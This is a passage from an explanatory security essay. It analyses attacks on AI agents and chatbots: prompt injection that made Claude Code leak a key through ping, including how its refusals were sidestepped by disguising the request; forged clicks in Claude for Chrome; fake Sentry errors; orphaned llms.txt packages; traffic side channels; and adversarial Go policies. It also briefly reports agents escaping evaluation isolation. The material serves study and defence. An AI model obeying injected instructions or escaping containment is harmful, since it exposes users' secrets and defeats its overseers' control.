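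The `ping` command checks whether another computer is responding. It looks harmless because it doesn't change or send any files. But if the user gives it a name instead of a numerical address, the computer must first look up the name in the domain name system (DNS), the Internet's directory. The lookup goes to a server that the domain's owner controls, so anyone who can make the computer look up a name that begins with a password can send that password to the owner.

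Rehberger hid an instruction in a source-code file. When Claude Code analysed the file, it read a secret key from the project's settings and ran `ping` with the key as part of the domain name. Claude refused when the instruction asked for this directly, so Rehberger disguised which file the instruction referred to. Claude also refused to contact domains that security testers commonly use, but it accepted one of Rehberger's own. These refusals depended on the attack looking familiar, much as Microsoft's classifier did in EchoLeak.

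Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and suggested removing the four commands from the list. Anthropic reported it fixed on 6 June. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". The paper marks it as breaking least privilege and secure information flow.

A year later, the same kind of premise proved false again. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes a leak through Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages could contact one of the site's domains without approval. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, so it was already present when Anthropic fixed the `ping` leak in version 1.0.4. Anyone who had checked at that point what else the agent could contact without approval, and whether data could leak that way, would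 have had a good chance of finding it.

### Information flow control

The paper's most relevant remedy for these leaks is information flow control. A permission system controls whether the agent may read a file, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. Information flow control labels each piece of data with where it came from or how secret it is. The label stays with the data as the program copies it or combines it with other data, and the system checks the label before the data leaves or triggers an action.

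In Claude Code, the key and any command containing it would carry the label "secret". A rule against sending secrets to unknown servers would block the `ping` if the designers had recognised a name lookup as a way of sending data. If they hadn't, the key would get out despite correct labels, for the same reason that the seL4 proof did not cover timing. In ChatGPT, a memory that came from a web page would carry the label "untrusted", and a rule could stop it from influencing later conversations.

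Labels are difficult to track through a language model. In an ordinary program, if c is the sum of a and b, then c needs only the labels of a and b. A language model processes everything in its context together, and nobody can yet say reliably which parts influenced the answer. The only safe label for the output is therefore the union of all the input labels, L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ … ∪ Lₙ, so a single untrusted email makes the whole answer untrusted. When the agent uses that answer in its next step, the labels keep accumulating. Researchers call this label explosion, and it ends with every piece of data having every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

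The paper suggests three ways to obtain narrower labels:

- estimating how much information each input contributes to the output, instead of treating every input as a full contributor
- removing or changing an input to see whether the agent's action changes
- tracing the influence of each input inside the model

All three are research directions rather than working defences. Designers also have to decide how finely to label text. A web-browsing agent could label text by its source site, which is coarse but feasible.

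Even accurate labels would sometimes stop an agent from doing legitimate work, such as sending a confidential figure to a colleague or following installation instructions from a website. Existing systems handle this with authorised exceptions, called declassification when they release a secret and endorsement when they let untrusted data count as trusted for a particular purpose. If the user has to authorise each exception, the design again depends on people reading what they approve.

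### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

All eleven attacks were public before the paper appeared, so it is fairer to test its principles on attacks it does not analyse. One of these concerns Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser, including on websites where the user is logged in.

In April 2026, the security company LayerX found that another browser extension could send arbitrary commands to the Claude extension by running a script on Anthropic's website, claude.ai. The Claude extension checked that a command came from that website, but not who had put it there. Anthropic responded in May by limiting such commands to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document.

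Researchers at Manifold Security then examined what starts a task. The extension waits for a click on a particular button on claude.ai (The Hacker News, 2026). Browsers mark whether each click came from the user or a script, but the extension did not check this mark. Another extension that could run scripts on claude.ai could therefore create the button and click it, which took Manifold six lines of code. By default, the user still had to approve the task, but it ran immediately if they had turned on "Act without asking" mode. Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May, and it was still not fixed on 14 July.

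Anthropic's earlier repair had limited what a stranger could ask for, but the design still assumed that a click shows what the user wants. An analyst working through the five questions could easily have missed this assumption. The closest question is the one about complete mediation, which requires the reference monitor to check each request against the policy. But every forged click did pass a check that the task was one of the nine, so the analyst could have answered that nothing bypasses the monitor. None of the five questions asks who is really making the request, which was the useful question here. The paper's attacker controls things the agent reads, such as web pages and documents, rather than another program in the same browser.

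The other principles are more useful for examining the design around the flaw. An analyst who asked about least privilege might have wondered why a button for onboarding new users could open their email. One who asked about human weakness would have considered that users might switch off the approval step. Asking about tamper resistance might have uncovered Manifold's other finding, that Claude's side panel skipped all permission checks if its address contained a certain setting. Only the extension could produce such an address, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to exploit it.

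Manifold proposes a one-line fix that rejects clicks generated by scripts. This would stop the attack they demonstrated, but presumably not an extension that disguises the button and waits for the user to click it, since that click would be genuine.

In August 2025, two days before Anthropic announced the extension, Simon Willison predicted that browser extensions of this type could not be built safely. He repeated the remark in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025). He was broadly correct, but he identified no specific flaw for a designer to fix. Anthropic took the extension out of beta in late August 2026, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). In September, Ofonagoro reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (2026) that malicious extensions could manipulate Claude's agent and the AI agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera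 Neon.

Asking who is making a request is useful for other products too. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a browser or phone to an agent on their computer. In November 2026, Weizman showed in *ThisBash Escape* that an extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman points out that other Claude features also let a website direct an agent on the user's machine.

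### Fake error reports and guidance files

Two other attacks from 2026 target coding agents through material that developers have good reason to consult. Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, calls one of them "agentjacking". It uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Websites that use Sentry contain a public key that lets any visitor's browser send an error report. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how an attacker uses this key to send a fake error whose text looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing it. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent reads the fake one and runs the command it recommends.

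Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It also found 2,388 organisations whose keys would have let an attacker do this. The agents ran the command even when they had been told to ignore untrusted data. Tenet told Sentry in June, but according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter for one specific piece of text, which an attacker could presumably reword.

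Sentry's key was reasonably safe to publish while people read the reports, since a fake report would mostly waste a developer's time. It became dangerous when agents began to act on the reports. An analyst could find this problem by asking the question about secure information flow, which is whose text can make the agent run a command. The answer is anyone who finds the key, and Sentry's documentation describes the key as safe to put in public code. Complete mediation would have helped much less. As The Next Web observes, nothing in the chain of events was unauthorised, so a monitor that checked every step against the existing permissions would have approved them all.

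The other attack needs no malicious text. Many companies publish a file called llms.txt that tells AI agents how to install and use their software. Researchers scanned 6,214 domains of defence contractors and other large companies, and found 120 such files that mentioned software packages or domains nobody had registered. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the researchers registered a few of these names and published packages that sent back a signal when run. Within an hour, they received a signal from a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed, and the records showed that agents such as Claude and Codex were involved.

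Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* explains that a name can end up without an owner if the writer mistypes it, the package moves, or the company lets its domain expire. The instructions were honest, but the writer assumed that the name belonged to whoever they had in mind. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, told Schneier's source that neither agents nor the people supervising them question a vendor's documentation.

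Of the five questions, the one about secure information flow is again the most helpful, but an analyst could apply it to the wrong thing. The file did come from the vendor, so a label based on its source would have marked it as trustworthy. The paper warns that knowing where data came from doesn't make it safe or correct. The analyst would have needed to trace the instruction to the package and ask who controls it. A rule against running code from unknown publishers would then stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from installing a lot of legitimate software.

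There had been specific warnings in this case. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered a package called react-codeshift. A language model had invented the name, and 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to install it. His empty package began to receive downloads. In June, webhosting.today (2026) identified llms.txt as a route for attacks, though it acknowledged that crawlers rarely requested the file. These warnings came from people who studied how package names and web files work, and they were more precise than anything the five principles alone would have produced.

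### Finding flaws or labelling them

Judging by these cases, the principles can direct an analyst to the right part of a design, but the analyst still needs to know what to look for there. The question about information flow leads quickly to Sentry's public key. But it also applies to every other source an agent reads and every service it contacts, and the analyst has to know that a name lookup sends data or that a package can lack an owner. The forged click shows a more serious weakness in the grid, because an analyst could have answered all five questions and still trusted the click. These judgements also benefit from hindsight. The paper explains how its principles could have prevented known attacks, but it did not test whether analysts could use them to find attacks on an unfamiliar design.

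*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba et al., 2026) sorts attacks differently. It records the trust boundary an attack crosses separately from the part of the system it affects and the security property it violates. This could help with a case like the forged click, since an analyst who lists the boundaries has to consider everyone who can send the agent a request. But the scheme doesn't record the order of events, so it doesn't describe a whole attack path.

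People can also disagree about what they are sorting. Truong-Le and colleagues had two researchers read the same sources independently and list the attacks. Between them they recorded 367, but only 164 appeared on both lists. When both had recorded and classified the same attack, they chose the same one of eight classes 79% of the time. Agreeing on an attack's class was apparently much easier than agreeing on what counted as a separate attack, which suggests that a table of classified attacks may not show how much judgement went into it.

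### Should designers trust the model?

The paper recommends keeping the model out of the trusted computing base. The safety argument should hold even if the model is fooled, has hidden faults, or has goals of its own. The reference monitor must therefore also withstand attacks by the model. A well-behaved model makes monitoring easier, but the argument can't depend on good behavior.

Defences inside the model prevent many attacks, and controls outside it take engineering work and can make an agent slower or less useful. The paper argues that making models robust still can't replace outside controls, because ordinary language is ambiguous and a model can misjudge what the user authorised. A model's behaviour can also vary between runs, and even one that always gives the same response to the same input may do something forbidden when an attacker changes the input slightly. Adding a second model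 as a guard does not solve this, because attackers have found inputs that defeat both models together. Nobody can prove that the guard works either, because there is no exact specification of what it should allow.

The forged click is strong evidence for the paper's position. The Hacker News notes that the attack worked whichever Claude model the user had chosen, because the fault was in the extension. Anthropic had written the instructions that the click triggered, so even a model that never obeyed a stranger would have followed them. By contrast, a model that could reliably recognise a fake error report would have stopped agentjacking. The paper acknowledges that the two kinds of defence can work together. In a system called CaMeL, for example, a model writes a plan and a separate program carries it out while enforcing the security policy.

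The opposite objection is that a sufficiently capable model will find a weakness in any enclosure. This objection gained force in 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their isolation during internal evaluations and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. The paper argues that an escape shows that designers applied the principles incompletely, not that containment is impossible. That may be right, but it is hard to refute, since anyone can describe any escape that way afterwards. The paper also acknowledges that containment is hard to build when it relies on large, general-purpose services.

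Its better argument is that people can examine an explicit policy. They can read why the system refused an action and check the rules against a specification instead of only trying known attacks. They can also tighten the policy safely, because removing a permission never allows something the policy used to forbid, as long as the enforcement stays the same. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this.

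There is little evidence so far about how well this works in practice. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues found in the literature, only 48 were meant to limit the damage after an attack had succeeded, for example by restricting what the agent could reach. The literature contained 660 pairings of a safeguard with an attack, but researchers had tested only 278 of them, and the safeguard gave strong protection in 32 of those tests.

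## What encrypted chats with language models reveal through packet size and timing

The attacks described so far all involved sending something to an AI system, such as an email or a forged click. But an eavesdropper can learn what someone is discussing with a chatbot just by recording the encrypted traffic, which an Internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi can easily do.

Chatbots encrypt their conversations with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the system behind the padlock in a browser. None of the attacks below breaks that encryption, so an eavesdropper who records every packet, the unit in which data travels across a network, still can't read a word of the question or the answer. But the eavesdropper can see how large each packet is and when it arrives. Security researchers call a leak through by-products like these a side channel, and Spectre used one too. The argument for privacy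 looks complete because the secret is in the words and encryption hides them, but it relies on an unstated premise that the words are all an eavesdropper can observe.

### How a sentence becomes a list of sizes

Modern TLS encryption hides what a message contains but largely preserves its length. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) gives the relationship as size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C, where C is a small constant. Most chatbots send each token as soon as the model produces it, because people like to see progress. An eavesdropper therefore gets a long series of sizes, which reveals more than the single size they would get if the chatbot sent its whole answer at once.

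Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, use the sentence "I need more details about your rash." The model produces it as eight tokens, and most words carry the space in front of them. If every packet also contains 100 bytes of other data (a figure chosen for this example), the traffic looks like this:

| Token | I | (space) need | (space) more | (space) details | (space) about | (space) your | (space) rash | . |
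|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Packet size | 101 | 105 | 105 | 108 | 106 | 105 | 105 | 101 |

The eavesdropper sees only the bottom row. They can find the constant by using the same chatbot, or guess it from the smallest packet, and then subtract it to get the middle row. They then know that the sentence has eight tokens and 36 characters. The last token is almost certainly a punctuation mark, because even the word "a" takes two bytes with its space. Some services resend the whole answer so far with each new token, in which case the eavesdropper subtracts the size of the previous packet instead.

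Getting from the middle row to the top one is harder. Weiss and colleagues count at least 880 English nouns with four letters and 905 with five. Nearly 800,000 sentences therefore fit the pattern "She has a ____ and a ____" when the first noun has four letters and the second has five.

### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

Weiss and colleagues trained two language models to choose among these candidates by translating the lengths into English. The first predicted the opening segment of an answer, roughly its first sentence, and the second predicted each later segment, using the previous prediction as context. They trained both on answers from GPT-4, which has a predictable style and many stock phrases. When they trained on ordinary web text instead, the success rate on opening segments fell from 55% to 5%, so the attack relied heavily on the chatbot's style and stock phrases.

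The 55% comes from a test on 10,000 answers. In 29% of them, the guess was also very close to the original in meaning. Both figures apply only to opening segments, although the paper's abstract presents them as shares of all responses. The success rate for whole answers was 38%. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that the published version gives 53% and 27% instead. On real traffic from four OpenAI and Microsoft services, the rate for opening segments ranged from 18% to 53%, and was lowest where the service sent tokens in pairs.

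The standard for success was lenient. One guess counted as successful even though it replaced "liver function" with "sleep patterns" in a sentence about the harms of alcohol. The words in those two phrases have the same lengths, so the eavesdropper could not tell them apart. The guess still revealed that the conversation mentioned alcohol, which might interest a user's employer.

An obvious fix is to hide the length of each token. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, did this by adding filler of random length to every message. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* traces similar leaks back to CRIME, a 2012 attack, so the general problem was well known before language-model chatbots existed.

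### Whisper Leak: detecting the topic

Jonathan Bar Or, then a security researcher at Microsoft, got the idea for the next attack from an older leak of this kind. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Whisper Leak* (2025), he recalls that a search engine used to return results as people typed. Few results came back for the letter Z and many for E, so someone watching the encrypted traffic could narrow down what the user had typed. He wondered whether chatbots leaked similarly. He first looked at some traffic by eye in Wireshark, a program that displays network packets. Starting this way was sensible, since collecting a full dataset from one provider later took about a week.

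Bar Or and his colleague Geoff McDonald tested whether an eavesdropper could tell, without recovering any text, that a conversation was about one particular topic. They chose the legality of money laundering, wrote 100 versions of a question about it, and put each one to 28 language models 100 times, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and delays, using 80 of the versions, and kept the other 20 for testing. They also inserted random extra spaces into every question, because a provider might otherwise have stored its work on the repeated questions and answered them faster. The classifiers would then have learned to recognise stored questions instead of money laundering.

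The paper's score combines the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic with the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would score around 50% on the paper's data. In the paper's table, the score was at least 98% for 13 of the 28 models, although the number given in its text is 17. Packet sizes carried most of the information. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100% after rounding, while delays alone gave at most 64%.

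Google's Gemini models scored 82% to 84%, perhaps partly because they send many tokens at a time. But grouping tokens doesn't guarantee a lower score, since Alibaba's Qwen models sent about four at a time and scored 99%.

### Finding a rare topic in heavy traffic

These scores come from a test in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. On a real network almost none would be, which makes the eavesdropper's task much harder. Suppose 100 conversations out of a million are about the topic. A classifier that finds all 100 but also flags 1% of the others will produce about 10,000 false positives, so only about one flag in a hundred will be correct.

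If there are 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, the share of flags that are right, called precision, is

precision = r / (r + 10,000 f)

where r is the share of target conversations the classifier finds and f is the share of unrelated ones it wrongly flags. McDonald and Bar Or project 100% precision for 17 of the models when r is 20%. In the formula, that requires f to be exactly zero, which no finite test can establish.

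The other figures in the same table imply that the test included about 2,340 unrelated conversations, so "100%" means the classifier flagged none of them. One false alarm would have raised f to about 0.0004 and cut the precision to under 5%. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own post on the research, tells readers to expect "no false alarms", but its caveat deserves more weight: the precision figures are projections limited by the volume and diversity of the data.

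A precision of 5% could still be very useful to a government. It would turn a search for one person in 10,000 into a search for about one in 20, and the police could investigate everyone on the shorter list or keep watching their traffic. McDonald and Bar Or found that their classifiers improved as they collected more data, but they tested only one topic under controlled conditions. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that this kind of surveillance needs a place to record the traffic and separately trained models for each provider, and that it gives only a probable answer.

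Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, used a classifier to sort conversations into six categories, such as writing code or summarising. It was right 67% of the time using only the traffic of the answers, compared with 17% for guessing. Every conversation belonged to one of the six categories, so this result is little evidence of how well a classifier could find a rare topic. They also recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task. The traffic of a single agent was enough to identify the team's task 67% to 78% of the time, depending on how the agents were organised.

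### Leaks from making models faster

Some of the techniques providers use to make language models faster create new side channels. In speculative decoding, a fast method guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Several tokens go out together in a large packet if the guesses are right, but only one goes out if they are wrong. Packet sizes therefore show which parts of the answer were easy to guess, and the pattern varies with the question.

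In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested whether an eavesdropper could tell from encrypted traffic which of 50 medical questions a patient had asked. With a server more than 1,500 miles away, their classifier identified the question 78% of the time when the model's wording varied little and 24% when it varied a lot, compared with 2% for random guessing. In separate tests on other systems, accuracy fell to between 19% and 40% when they rephrased the questions in ways the classifier had not been trained on.

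Padding every token to the same length does not stop this attack, because the number of tokens in a packet still varies. Despite such padding, Wei and colleagues could identify the question more than half the time. Anyone who fixed the leak that Weiss and colleagues found and then adopted speculative decoding to save time would have introduced another leak.

Prompt caching can leak a prompt to another customer of the same provider. A model processes the whole prompt before it answers, and its results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts start with the same text, the server can therefore store its work on that text and reuse it for the second prompt. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) found that this reuse cut the wait for the first token of the answer to about a fifth of the usual time. An attacker who knows how a victim's prompt begins can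 try different continuations and see which one gets a fast response. That continuation is probably in the cache, and the attacker can repeat the process to recover the prompt piece by piece. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) was an early demonstration of such attacks.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers sent long prompts of random letters from one account, sent prompts with the same beginning from another, and compared the response times with those for new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, including OpenAI, at least one model shared its cache among all customers. After the researchers reported this to the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

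That repair relied on the assumption that everyone using one organisation's account trusts each other. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests on to many providers, through its own account by default, so these customers look like one organisation to the provider. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested three providers in late 2025 and found that none of them shared caches between accounts when customers connected directly, but all three shared caches between OpenRouter's customers. At one of them, Groq, every test request sent through OpenRouter reused work from another customer's prompt.

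Fahey did not need to measure delays to discover this at Groq, because its replies include the number of tokens that came from the cache. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider accounts. Fahey used random prompts and did not try to read anyone's real prompts. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but Fahey heard nothing more after giving the company access.

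### What the defences cost

Padding every packet to the same size was the only complete defence that Wei and colleagues tested. It cut the eavesdropper's accuracy to the level of guessing, but each packet then carried 230 times as much data, not counting technical overhead. Random filler required only five to eight times as much data. It brought accuracy close to guessing for two of the speculative decoding methods they tested, but only from 100% to about 30% for a third, REST. Grouping the tokens from 20 rounds of speculative decoding into one packet still left accuracy at 52% for REST, and would have made the answer appear in bursts.

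McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random filler, sending tokens in groups of five, and inserting dummy packets on versions of GPT-4o mini. Each defence lowered the classifier's score by only three to five percentage points, from about 98%. They chose this model for their summary because the defences worked poorly on it. Grouping tokens worked much better on most other models. Dummy packets keep the answer flowing smoothly but double or triple the traffic.

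Microsoft nevertheless thinks random filler probably makes the attack impractical. This is plausible because, when the topic is rare, even a small rise in false alarms sharply lowers the attack's precision. But Microsoft was evaluating its own fix, and only against the attacks known at the time.

OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI adds random text of varying length to each piece of the answer, in a field called "obfuscation". Other providers declined to make changes or did not reply.

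In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of building a chatbot service and found full defences in only one. After collecting examples by using the same service themselves, they recovered about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations. They report that OpenAI pads traffic only for its own web chatbot, not for developers who build on its models. This conflicts with McDonald and Bar Or's account, though the two teams may have measured at different times. Zhang and colleagues also note that most companies that build on someone else's model cannot easily add padding, so a provider's fix may not protect users of those companies' apps.

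Microsoft advises worried users to choose providers with protections, turn off streaming where possible, or use a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN is the weakest of these options because *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) notes that observers can often still recognise which websites a VPN user visits.

Caching needs different defences. Giving each customer a separate cache stops the leak, but the server then repeats a lot of work. Addagada proposes separating customers only from the point where their prompts differ, and estimates from a simulation that this would keep 93% of the benefit. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the shared cache and counts how many different continuations people try after a sensitive beginning. Once there are too many, it delays the replies so that they seem not to have come from the cache, while the processor does other work.

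In their tests, this reduced three known attacks to roughly the level of guessing. Their proof assumes that the secret has so many possible values that an attacker must try many of them. That is true of a password but not of the answer to a yes-or-no question on a medical form, which an attacker could presumably find before the delays began.

### Listing what an outsider can measure

These cases suggest a way to search for side channels before anyone has published an attack. The analyst lists everything an outsider can measure, then asks what each quantity depends on. If the answer includes something secret, there may be a leak. For a chatbot, the list might begin like this:

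| What an outsider can measure | What it depends on | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each packet | Length and number of the tokens in it | Wording, topic, or which question someone asked |
| Total length of the answer | What the user asked for | Kind of task, or the language of a translation |
| Delay before the first token | Prompt length, server load, caching | Whether someone else sent the same text |
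| Delays between packets | Model, server load, speculative decoding | Which model is answering, and sometimes the topic |
| Usage figures in the reply | Caching | Whether someone else sent the same text |

The analyst needs a separate list of what each kind of outsider can observe. An eavesdropper can't read the usage figures because they are encrypted, but another customer receives them with every reply.

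Ordinary testing is unlikely to find these leaks. Developers use caching and speculative decoding because they make a model faster without making its answers worse, so a test that checks only the answers will find nothing wrong. The leaks come from how a real machine carries out the computation described in the design. Rounding error arises in a similar way.

The list also helps in judging a fix. Random filler changes the packet sizes in the first row but not the delays. Even the size information can be hard to remove, because different measurements overlap. Pouryousef and colleagues correctly identified which of ten models was answering 96% of the time, and removing either the packet sizes or the delays from their data made almost no difference, because statistics about bursts of packets, which combine sizes with timing, contained nearly the same information.

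An analyst can't be sure the list is complete, just as the developers of seL4 couldn't be sure their model included every channel. The list also doesn't show how strong each leak is. Nearly everything a computer does affects its timing a little, and most of these effects are too small to exploit. Someone has to measure them, and Bar Or's example suggests starting with a quick look at the traffic.

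## A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak opponent

Most of the attacks described so far began when a person noticed or suspected a particular weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, instead trained a second AI system to find a weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker beat KataGo in nearly every game, but it plays so badly that human amateurs defeat it.

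In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures all of its stones.

### Why KataGo looked safe

KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses both to explore how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that the 2022 version played like a weak professional without search and became better than any human when it used more than about 128 visits.

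A program that trains this way always plays an opponent that is also training to win, so training should expose its weaknesses and correct them. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training only approximates these idealised forms, but enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019 and, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the flaws they later found.

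The unstated premise was that a program that beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones, as strong human players usually do. Self-play doesn't establish this because it tests a program only against opponents that play as it does, and a weak player may reach positions that two strong players would never create.

Earlier work gave reasons to doubt the premise. Image classifiers that matched human accuracy still failed on slightly altered pictures. Some of the same researchers had also trained attackers that beat simulated robots, although those robots performed below human level and may simply have lacked skill. The immediate inspiration was a board position that Michael Dennis, a member of the team, had devised to confuse KataGo. The paper shows a hand-made position of this kind, in which Black can always win by joining two groups whenever White threatens to separate them. KataGo, playing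 both sides, lost as Black 40% of the time. Such a position would be very unlikely to arise in a real game, so the team still had to find out whether an opponent could lead KataGo into a mistake using only legal moves.

### Training an attacker against a frozen victim

The researchers called their copy of KataGo the victim and the attacking program the adversary. They froze the victim so it could not learn from its defeats. The adversary played the victim about a million times and trained only on its own moves, since the aim was to beat the victim rather than imitate it.

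A Go program normally uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves. That would have given the adversary wrong predictions, so its search used the victim's network instead. This requires grey-box access, which means the attacker can run the network on any position but cannot read the numbers inside it. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this access.

The adversary started from a random network. It would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo and learned little, so it first played against early, weak versions. Once it was winning more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more deeply.

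Go ends when both players pass, and the first successful adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. Some people thought the result was a technicality, because human players would have agreed to remove the adversary's hopeless stones before counting. The researchers replied that KataGo had lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use.

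They also blocked the trick. A new rule stopped the victim from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against this protected victim, they got an adversary with a completely different attack, which also worked against KataGo without the new rule:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
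|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo but was not a practical defence, since 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits to find the saving move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

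### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The new attack starts with a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, as a good player would, and its stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it.

In one typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began building the small group on move 20 and started to encircle KataGo's stones on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere, and from then on the ring was lost. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

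David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that information travels around the ring inside the network, which doesn't detect when it has returned to a point it has already counted. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. To test whether the ring shape causes the error, Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones, which broke the ring but left the best move and the likely winner the same. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. This supports the idea that the shape causes the error, but it doesn't confirm Wu's explanation.

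People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

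The adversary is a poor Go player. A Go novice on the research team beat it, and in more than 2,300 games on a public server it earned a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu. It was at some disadvantage on the server because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if KataGo were playing, but the researchers doubted that better predictions would have helped much. The adversary therefore beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to amateurs.

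An early, much weaker version of KataGo resisted one of the adversary's intermediate attacks better than the 2022 version did. According to the team's analysis, the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones even though it had not recognized the danger.

### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions that contained rings, and picked or adapted many of those positions by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. It won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 7 out of 40 at 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings.

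Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair again after more training, along with two others. Each time, they trained a new adversary against the repaired program:

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Another kind of ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
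| | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with positions from both attacks added, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 4,096 | 59% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of network | Ring in the centre of the board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this. The adversary can then rescue a group that had seemed dead. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with this rule and its network receives a list of the moves it forbids. Wu added positions from this attack and the newer ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift adversary won none of its 200 test games, and the older ring adversary won only 3% at 4,096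 visits. But Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that made larger rings.

The second defence automated this cycle. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained an adversary to beat the improved KataGo. With at least a little search, each new KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary still beat the final version at the rates shown above. The rings varied in size, position and contents, and KataGo's network did not generalise across them. A person who could defend against one could almost certainly defend against them all, for example by capturing the small group inside before the adversary captured the ring.

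The third defence was a program that Tseng and colleagues trained with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so perhaps KataGo could not recognise a large ring as a whole. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two out of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, still beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained adversary won 78% at a much higher search level. The convolutional design is therefore not the cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

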